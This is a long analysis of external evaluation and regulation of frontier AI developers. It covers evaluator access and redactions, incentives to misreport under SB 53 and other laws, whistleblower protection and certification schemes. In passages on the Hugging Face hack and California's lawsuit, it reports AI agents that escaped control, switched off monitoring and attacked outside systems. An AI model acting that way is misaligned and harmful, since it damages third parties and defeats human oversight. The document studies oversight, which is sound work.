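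| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves staff in advance; Apollo can ask for others |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories that the two sides agreed beforehand | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator can say about redactions | METR can dispute them publicly without revealing the content | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

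Apollo's assignment shows how to turn a vague assurance into claims that somebody can check. Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's training gave models a reason to work against the company's intentions, whether tough testing can provoke them to do so, whether they have tried to do so during internal use, and whether the company could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Each claim can be checked against particular records. To check the claim about internal use, for example, Apollo can look through behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring systems have flagged.

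The rule on conversations is stricter. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that colleagues skipped a safety test. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, for instance from the test logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The public would then know that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but not that it was a claim about a skipped safety test.

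OpenAI's other three assessors have different assignments. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse models during training to find and fix problems. It will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is partly engineering help.

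Critics say that this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve individual team members and decide whom they may speak to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

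Anthropic's broader programme also has limits. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's access and right to publish after the review.

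Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for the government, and the bank can't choose a different one or negotiate what the examiner may see.

### What METR learned inside Anthropic

METR's November 2026 report on the pace of development at Anthropic is the best example so far of what deep access can reveal. The investigation began before the embedded programme, on different terms. METR's staff interviewed about 15 key employees and saw test scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, internal surveys and records of the company's spending on running AI agents.

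Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the speed had doubled (Benzinga, 2026). It had also become less confident in this judgement, because some of its tests were now too easy to measure further improvement.

METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It said that, given other uncertainties, the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI.

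These figures don't directly contradict Anthropic's, because the August report described how much AI was speeding up research, while METR measured how fast the models were improving, whatever the cause, and included two more months of data. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR had read a private version of the August report and other unpublished data when it judged that the public version understated the acceleration.

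The document that Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so a regulator that tracked only compute would have missed it.

Access also helped METR discount weak evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave this little weight because people had answered without much thought and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. The findings surprised METR's team, which had not expected substantial acceleration, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

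METR still depended on Anthropic for much of what it saw. Two Anthropic researchers collected data for METR, analysed some of it and commented on the work. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. McCandlish says METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions, and METR's criticism of the August report suggests that it did. But even an independent evaluator can be misled if a developer carefully chooses which data to share.

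### What the redactions removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR could publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether the findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on it, because it included most of the best evidence.

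METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. If that is right, progress could accelerate further. But readers can't examine METR's reasons, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of these possible bottlenecks. METR itself isn't confident in the conclusion and admits that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

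METR says much of the redacted evidence was open to several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure about it. The redactions therefore matter more than they would if the evidence had been clear-cut, because another expert might have reached a different conclusion. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

Redactions don't always do this much damage. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that models might sabotage the company's work, and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked.

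In 2026, Anthropic worried that the evidence could help competitors. That concern applies to publication, but much less to a regulator that can keep secrets. Such a regulator could read all 100 pages and ask a second team to interpret the evidence independently. thezvi supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for this kind of information. Under the newer terms for embedded evaluators, Anthropic can redact only narrow categories of information, so less of METR's next report may be redacted.

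### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays?

Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their evaluators and negotiate what those evaluators may publish. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened. Anthropic replied that the sources' account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

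The companies have reason to worry about secrets. An evaluator that works for several developers gains experience and doesn't depend on any one of them, but its staff could carry valuable information to a competitor. To reduce this risk, METR keeps its embedded team's work at Anthropic secret from the rest of its staff, including people who work with Anthropic on other projects. Reuters reports that the two sides also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators, which would protect secrets but might discourage other employees from speaking freely.

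Donors fund METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It does not accept payment from AI developers, but it does accept free access to their models, which it uses for its own research and for evaluations. This access is a weaker tie than a fee, but METR's work would be much harder if developers withdrew it.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for this work. Accenture is a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments use AI, so it gains when customers trust the technology. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture may be large enough to meet that standard, but a small auditor with one big client would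 not meet it. Anthropic accepts that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

An auditor that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient, and leniency can ruin a scheme that relies on audits. In Fryer's audit menu with full liability, the auditor had to catch at least 47.5% of risky developers for the menu to separate them from safe ones. If the auditor reported only half of the serious dangers it found, it would have to find at least 95% of all serious dangers for the menu to still work.

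A regulator could choose the auditor itself and pay it from a levy on all large developers. A developer could then no longer reward a lenient auditor with another contract. New York and Illinois already plan to charge large developers to cover the cost of running their schemes, and a similar charge could fund audits. But a developer might be less open with an auditor it hadn't chosen, and the regulator would need enough expertise to choose well.

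Time also limits what a regulator can check. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated, two of them from METR. They spent six days on site and had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

The people who could do such work often have ties to the developers. Conrad Stosz, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, works at Transluce, which is now assessing OpenAI. Since working on the report, another writer has joined Anthropic, a third has moved to the California office that receives developers' risk summaries, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. This doesn't mean the report was biased, but a regulator that wanted auditors who understood the most advanced models and had no ties to the companies building them would have few people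 to choose from.

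## When does it pay to misreport, and what have the first disputes shown?

Suppose a developer has promised to hold back a model if more than 5 of 500 attempts to get its help with a biological weapon succeed. Eight succeed, but the developer reports three, giving a false account of risk. Another developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP but reports 9 × 10^25, which is a false figure for activity. Both are misreporting because they know the truth and hide it to get lighter treatment.

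A developer that finds three successes, reports three and concludes that its model is safe can also make an honest mistake, perhaps because its testers weren't inventive enough. The regulator receives the same report from this developer as from the one that hid five successes. A penalty can deter a lie, but not a mistake that the developer doesn't know it is making. It may still persuade the developer to test more carefully.

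### When a lie pays

A developer that cares only about money will misreport if

gain from misreporting > chance of detection × penalty

A developer pays the fine only if somebody notices the lie and the state then sues and wins, so "detection" has to cover all of these steps.

A lie about risk is harder to punish than a lie about compute. If a developer reports one compute figure and an investigator finds that the training run used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP instead, the report was wrong, and the investigator can often use the developer's own logs to show that it knew. A developer accused of lying about risk can reply that it believed its claim. If the state has a 50% chance of showing that the claim was wrong, and then a 20% chance of showing that the developer had no good reason to believe it, the chance of showing both is 10%. Deterring a lie that would gain the developer $10 million would then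 take a penalty of $100 million.

California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, in the text that AGORA reproduces. A developer that gained $10 million from a single violation would be $9 million ahead even if the state were certain to catch it. According to the California Assembly analysis, amendments reduced the cap from $10 million.

The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations, which the statute doesn't specify. Suppose a large frontier developer wrongly decides that the law doesn't cover it and releases three covered models in a year. It doesn't publish a safety framework or the three release reports, and it doesn't send the state four quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. If each of these eight missing documents counts as a violation, the developer owes at most $8 million, which is still less than it gained.

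The other laws set very different maximums. The National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the Illinois figures, and Governor Hochul announced the same amounts for New York.

| Law | Maximum fine | Violations needed to match a gain of 10 million, if detection is certain |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | One |
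| California | $1 million per violation | Ten |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Four |
| South Korea | 30 million won (about $20,000), for example for ignoring a corrective order | About 500 |

The figure for New York and Illinois assumes that a court would treat the second violation in a single case as a "later" one. If it did, penalties for the eight missing documents could reach $22 million.

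Only the EU's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, so a 1 in 30 chance of paying it offsets a gain of €10 million. For a start-up that faces the €15 million maximum, the chance has to be two in three to offset the same gain. The European Commission can also impose these fines separately for incorrect or misleading answers to its requests for information.

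California's vetoed SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing used for training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes. At 2024 prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million, so the maximums would have been about $7 million and $21 million. For a run ten times as large, they would have been ten times as high. But this would have given developers a second reason to understate their compute, since a lower figure would have meant a lower fine.

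SB 53's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The statute also bars smaller frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but it sets no fine for those that do. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, so a rival or member of the public who discovers a violation has to persuade that office to act.

Fines are only part of what a developer can lose. A court might make it give up the gain. Misreporting then pays if

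gain > chance of detection × (penalty + gain + other losses)

If a developer gains $10 million by misreporting and faces a $1 million fine and no other losses, the state needs a 91% chance of catching it to deter it. If being caught would also cost the developer $40 million in business, a 20% chance is enough. For a well-known developer, the loss of business may therefore deter misreporting far more than SB 53 does. A start-up with limited liability, however, can ignore any loss beyond its assets.

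### How the laws treat honest mistakes

SB 53's ban on false statements exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The EU can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Under both laws, a developer that tested its model carefully but reached the wrong conclusion should be safe from a fine for reporting that conclusion.

California's exception requires a developer's statement to be reasonable as well as honest. Without the reasonableness requirement, developers could profit by not testing for dangers. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 30% chance of revealing a danger that the developer would have to spend $50 million to fix. A developer that cared only about these costs would skip the test, save $16 million on average and honestly say that it knew of no danger. The exception shouldn't protect a developer that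 avoided an obvious test, because its statement would be unreasonable.

SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements but not missing documents. A developer that honestly calculates 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure is 1.01 × 10^26 might not publish the required documents, and it would have no good-faith defence. It is odd that the law expressly excuses a reasonable mistake about catastrophic risk but not a 5% error in calculating compute. A court could still impose a small fine, since the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

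### Which reports to audit

A regulator with few auditors has to decide whom to check. *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) studies a monopoly that can exaggerate its costs to get a higher price, and a regulator that can pay for an audit. The best policy is to audit firms that report high costs, because that is what a dishonest firm would report. A firm that reports low costs gets a low price, so it has nothing to gain by understating them, and auditing it would waste money.

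In a tiered system, regulators should audit the reports that earn lighter treatment. Suppose 8 developers report runs above 10^26 FLOP and 40 report runs below it, and the regulator can afford six audits a year, which always uncover false figures. If it audits only the 8, a developer that falsely claims to be below the threshold has no chance of being caught. If it audits six of the 40 at random, the chance is 15%, and a fine of about $67 million would deter a developer that stands to gain $10 million by misreporting. If the regulator can use records of chip ownership to rule out 28 of the 40 as too small to have crossed the threshold, the chance for the remaining 12 rises to 50%, and a fine of $20 million is enough. Illinois's yearly audits, by contrast, cover only developers that have placed themselves in the strict tier.

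The same reasoning applies to claims about risk. An EU provider that argues its model poses no systemic risk is asking for lighter treatment, as is a US developer that concludes its model lacks an ability that would trigger extra safeguards. A developer that declares its model dangerous usually isn't asking for lighter treatment, although it might exaggerate the danger to impress investors.

Baron and Besanko assume that the regulator can commit to its audits in advance. That commitment is hard to keep. If the policy works, developers tell the truth and the audits find nothing, so a legislature looking for savings may cut them, and developers would then gain by lying again. Audits are also imperfect. In Baron and Besanko's model, an honest firm sometimes pays a penalty because of a misleading result, and the regulator has to set prices high enough to compensate. An AI regulator that can't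 raise a developer's prices would do better to fine only discrepancies too large for honest error to explain.

### Lower penalties for developers that report themselves

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) found that a government can save money without weakening deterrence by fining offenders less if they report themselves. Suppose the fine for hiding a violation is $50 million and the chance of detection is 20%. A developer that keeps quiet expects to pay $10 million, so if the fine for a self-reported violation is just under $10 million, the developer will report. The expected fine for breaking the rule barely changes, so the discount hardly encourages violations. The government doesn't have to investigate developers that report themselves, and it learns about the danger sooner.

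Developers that confess should get a discount, since they would keep quiet if they had to pay $30 million. They should still pay something, or they could break the rule whenever they liked and report it afterwards. The offer should also end once an investigation begins, or developers will wait to see whether anyone suspects them.

For AI, reducing fines for developers that report their own violations would help most with violations that outsiders can hardly detect, such as an understated compute total or a model that escaped its controls inside the company. California's current fines are too low to allow much of a reduction. If the fine is the maximum $1 million and the chance of detection is 20%, a developer that stays silent about a violation would pay $200,000 on average, so the fine for confessing would have to be less than that. SB 53 lets a developer amend an incident report when it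 learns more, but it sets no reduced fine for a developer that admits a violation.

Admitting a misreport can also expose a developer to more than the fine. If the admission gives other agencies and private plaintiffs the evidence they need to sue, the developer won't come forward just for a discount on one penalty.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "high" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety commitments. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing this coding model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that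 these safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework requires those safeguards only when a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI conceded in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could be read as requiring safeguards for internal use of any model with high cyber capability. It promised to clarify what it meant.

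The critics didn't accept this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any confusion before the release. It also said OpenAI couldn't prove that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public tests of how well AI completes tasks on its own.

The evidence on autonomy is mixed. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitutes. In simulated attacks on computer networks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80% of scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI took this as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". But Irregular, a security company, gave the model a different set of attacks that required long chains of decisions, and the model completed none of them. Even if the model was more autonomous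 than its predecessor, that doesn't show that its autonomy had reached a dangerous level.

OpenAI published the disputed interpretation when it released the model, which a company trying to conceal a violation would be unlikely to do. But that interpretation made the safeguards depend on an ability that OpenAI couldn't measure well, and OpenAI judged both the wording and the measurement. A court would have to decide whether "complying" with a framework means following what the developer wrote or what it says it meant. If courts read ambiguous wording against the developer, as they often do with the party that drafted a contract, developers will have a reason to write their frameworks clearly.

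SB 53 would have let OpenAI change the framework, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that this made the alleged violation especially embarrassing, because the law requires little more than a voluntary plan and honesty about it.

When Nolan asked about the case, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. No public enforcement action over the release appears to have followed by early December 2026.

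A similar argument began in July, after OpenAI's experimental models hacked Hugging Face. Critics told Fortune (2026) that one of the models seemed to meet the framework's "critical" standard for cybersecurity, which is above "high". Johnston pointed out that the models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented but didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether the models met the standard. These models were different from GPT-5.3-Codex, so the hack doesn't settle what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

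### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack. It was the first state lawsuit over cyberattacks by the company's models, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, according to Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

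The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while removing safeguards from them and missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. It says the company broke its internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

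OpenAI says it has worked extensively and transparently to understand the problem. Since the hack, it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. In the CBS News article *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a spokesperson says the suit seems to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

No court has tested any of the allegations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December.

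The complaint's title page lists two legal grounds, public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers misleading business practices. It doesn't list SB 53. One possible reason is that SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. Another possible reason is that penalties under the Unfair Competition Law can be large. The fine is at most $2,500 per violation, but a court can count a violation for each customer a company misled, so fines for misleading 4,000 customers could match a gain of $10 million. The order to give up profits would be in addition to those fines.

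The older law is also stricter about mistakes. California courts ask whether a business practice is likely to deceive the public, and the state doesn't have to prove that the company meant to. If OpenAI sincerely and reasonably believed that its test environment was secure, that belief might protect it under SB 53, but it would be a weaker defence under the older law.

Much of the dispute is about what the state can find out. California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September and says the company hasn't answered his office's detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. In the complaint, he describes the response as public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to.

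Some of the state's evidence came from OpenAI's disclosures. Bonta cites the company's October report that its agents could switch off monitoring, and a later research paper in which it found that more capable models are harder to supervise. In September OpenAI had adopted a policy of disclosing incidents even when it was unsure of their significance. If disclosure mainly helps the state build a case, other developers may conclude that they should disclose less, which is the problem Kaplow and Shavell's discount is meant to solve. But Reuters reports that AI companies have often revealed such incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after outside researchers found them, and a state that never used what companies admitted would give them no reason to prevent the next incident. A reduced penalty for prompt disclosure would avoid both problems, but California has no such reduction for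 AI incidents.

Measuring compute perfectly would not have settled either dispute. OpenAI publicly responded to the Midas Project by saying that it had complied with the law, not that its model was too small to be covered. California's case concerns what OpenAI said about its safeguards and how well they worked. One dispute began when a watchdog compared two documents and the other when the victim of a hack noticed it, so neither came from a routine regulatory check.

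### Employees as a source of detection

A company can't easily hide a false report from the employees who do the work. Suppose ten employees know that a report is false and each has a 5% chance of telling the authorities, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, which is enough for a $25 million penalty to deter a lie that would gain the company $10 million. If fear of dismissal cuts each employee's chance to 2%, the overall chance falls to 18%, and the same penalty no longer deters the lie.

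Lying about compute may be riskier for a company than lying about safety, because engineers, accountants and the people who buy chips can all see that the numbers don't match. Fewer employees can judge whether a safety claim is false, and they may disagree with one another.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

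These protections cover reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. They don't cover reports to outside evaluators or journalists. They also don't apply to employees of a company whose models all stay below 10^26 FLOP, although California's general whistleblower law still does. In Illinois, the ban on false statements takes effect in January 2027, but whistleblower protection starts a year later, according to The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Employees who expose a false statement during that year will have to rely on other laws for protection.

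The gap for outside evaluators matters because of OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, which became public on 1 October 2026. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

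OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company denies that the dismissals "were about safety concerns or speaking out". *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, says the company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the secret designs of its models. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in their chats with that person.

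The researchers dispute this account and say OpenAI never told them in writing what information it accused them of mishandling. Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which he says was his job. Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email, using access it had given her for recruiting and she had asked it to remove. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they said in the letter that they had acted within the company's working norms and that its statements about them had left former colleagues "afraid to speak".

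Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. Someone hiding a leak might use disappearing messages, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. A company also has good reason to keep its designs secret, and Anthropic generally withholds the same kind of information from METR's embedded team.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. It hasn't, and in November it named METR as one of its four outside assessors. The effect on employees is harder to observe, because nobody can count the concerns that people decide not to raise. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive to protect whistleblowers.

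Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who want to warn an evaluator about a false safety claim now have to consider that evaluators aren't on SB 53's list of protected recipients. They could safely send the warning to the Attorney General instead, but that office has less technical expertise than METR and doesn't work on site at the developer. California could close the gap by adding evaluators engaged by the developer to the list. These evaluators have already agreed to keep the company's secrets, so confiding in them would carry little risk.

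## Would safe developers volunteer for closer oversight?

Fines and whistleblower laws deal with developers that try to avoid scrutiny. A safe developer might volunteer for more scrutiny if it got something in return. In an opt-in tier, developers that agree to audits or certification receive a reward, such as protection from some lawsuits or a seal that customers trust. This is a simple menu with two options, joining or carrying on as before.

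Regulators would like joining to be a sign of safety. Whether it is depends on who values the reward most.

### Protection from lawsuits in return for certification

Dean Ball, a policy writer who has advised the White House on AI, proposed a scheme of this kind in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to write safety and security standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies, which would audit the developer once a year. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models could no longer sue the developer for damages.

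The protection wouldn't cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It wouldn't cover harm from the developer's own use of its models either, so the victim of an attack like the one on Hugging Face could still sue. Ball also suggests that lawmakers could weaken or remove the protection when harm exceeds a certain level, such as $500 million in damage.

Ball argues that victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and that AI developers are in a similar position when criminals use their products. He expects competing private bodies to keep up with the technology better than a government agency, and to be harder for lobbyists to capture.

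But risky developers have the most to gain from this protection. In the earlier example, the safe developer expected to pay $10 million in damages and the risky one $100 million. If all the harm came from misuse by customers, certification would save each developer the full amount. If certification cost $20 million and every applicant passed, only risky developers would apply.

A lower price would bring in safe developers but wouldn't keep the risky ones out. Only a strict certifier can do that. If applying costs c, both of these conditions must hold:

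safe developer's chance of passing × $10 million > c

risky developer's chance of passing × $100 million ≤ c

The certifier therefore has to pass risky developers less than a tenth as often as safe ones. If applying costs $5 million and safe developers always pass, it has to reject at least 95% of risky ones.

Publishing failed applications would make it easier for the certifier to deter risky developers. If a failure cost a developer $20 million in lost business, rejecting about 80% of risky applicants would be enough to keep them from applying. Fryer's audit menu relies on the same effect.

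Competition among certifiers makes it harder to screen out risky developers. If four certifiers pass 3% of risky developers and a fifth passes 30%, a risky developer will apply to the fifth, for an expected net gain of $25 million. Ball proposes that the government audit the certifiers too. If it withdrew a certifier's licence, all of that certifier's clients would lose their protection, which gives safe developers a reason to avoid a lax one. But a government might hesitate to expose several large companies to lawsuits at once because of their certifier's mistake.

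Small developers may not apply at all. With limited liability, a safe start-up with $50 million in assets expects to pay only $500,000 in damages, so it has little reason to spend $5 million to avoid them.

### What lawmakers have done with the idea

By late 2026, several legislatures had taken up the idea of private certifiers, which they usually call independent verification organisations. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and campaigns for this model, welcomed a Virginia law that requires a state commission to study the model. In May, Connecticut's legislature passed a bill with a pilot programme. Fathom says companies whose products pass will receive a seal of approval and evidence to support them in court.

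Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July. According to Fathom, the act would license competing verifiers and hold verifiers and developers to the same standard, which is whether they adequately mitigate catastrophic risk. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable.

California went further in September, when Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set the state's first standards for outside audits of AI, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported. Despite that headline, Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that audits remain optional for developers but can help reduce a company's liability for harm.

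The California laws also try to keep auditors independent. An auditor can't review its own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had significant responsibility at the company for the work being audited. This matters because people often move between developers and evaluators. Auditors must register with the state from 2029, although Newsom has since ordered agencies to bring some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year.

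These rewards are much weaker than the protection Ball proposed, but they don't remove the adverse selection. If an audit cut every developer's expected damages by a fifth, it would be worth $2 million to the safe developer and $20 million to the risky one. The audit would be worth more to the safe developer only if courts examined each developer's actual conduct and gave the audit little weight when the developer had been careless. For example, an audit that halved the safe developer's expected damages would have to cut the risky developer's by less than 5%.

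Some developers don't want liability protection in exchange for closer oversight. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He wants both regulation and liability because he thinks neither is enough alone. This would preserve a developer's financial reason to be careful, but the government could not offer its most obvious reward for volunteering.

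### Promising to pay for harm

A developer could volunteer for more liability instead of less. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) studies voluntary liability in a different kind of AI service. A radiology practice, for example, might let AI write its reports and rely on its staff to catch the errors. Patients can't tell from a well-written report whether anyone competent checked it. But the practice can promise to pay them if an error gets through, and a practice with competent staff will pay less often.

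Insurance can ruin this signal. Suppose an AI developer pledges $100 million to the victims if its models cause serious harm. Half of all developers are safe, with a 1% chance of having to pay, and half are risky, with a 10% chance. The insurer covering the pledge adds no profit margin.

| Who bears the cost | Expected cost to a safe developer | Expected cost to a risky developer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
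| The developer pays everything | $1 million | $10 million | $9 million |
| An insurer pays everything and charges everyone the same premium | $5.5 million | $5.5 million | None |
| The developer pays 20%; the insurer charges everyone the same premium | $4.6 million | $6.4 million | $1.8 million |
| The developer pays 20%; the insurer has a 50% chance of discovering its risk and charging accordingly | $2.8 million | $8.2 million | $5.4 million |

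In the second row, the pledge doesn't distinguish safe developers from risky ones, because both can buy it at the same price. It can distinguish them only if developers bear some of the damages themselves or the insurer charges riskier developers more.

Bauer proves this for service providers. The gap between what an incompetent provider and a competent one expect to pay is

gap = t × D × ι × Δρ, where ι = r + (1 + λ)(1 − r)q

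D is the size of the pledge, t is the chance that the AI fails and the client could prove it, and Δρ is how much more often the competent provider catches the failure. r is the share of the pledge that the provider pays out of its own funds, q is the chance that the insurer's audit reveals the provider's competence, and λ is the insurer's margin. If r and q are both zero, the gap is zero too. In the last row of the table, r is 0.2, q is 0.5 and λ is 0, so ι is 0.6 and 60% of the original $9 million gap remains.

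A gap isn't quite enough, because clients must also be willing to pay the right amount for competence. Bauer's separation condition is

k + b_H × D ≤ G ≤ k + b_F × D

G is the extra amount that clients will pay for a provider they believe to be competent, and k is the fixed cost of the pledge. For each unit pledged, b_H is the net cost to a competent provider and b_F the net cost to an incompetent one. If the first inequality holds, the competent provider gains by pledging, and if the second holds, the incompetent one loses. In one of Bauer's examples, the pledge costs the competent provider 0.051 and the incompetent one 0.117 in the model's units. Clients pay an extra 0.1, so only the competent provider makes the pledge.

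More insurance money doesn't make a pledge better at separating providers if the insurer doesn't look at whom it is insuring. The range of values of G over which a single pledge can work is at most

tΔρ × [W + (1 + λ)qK]

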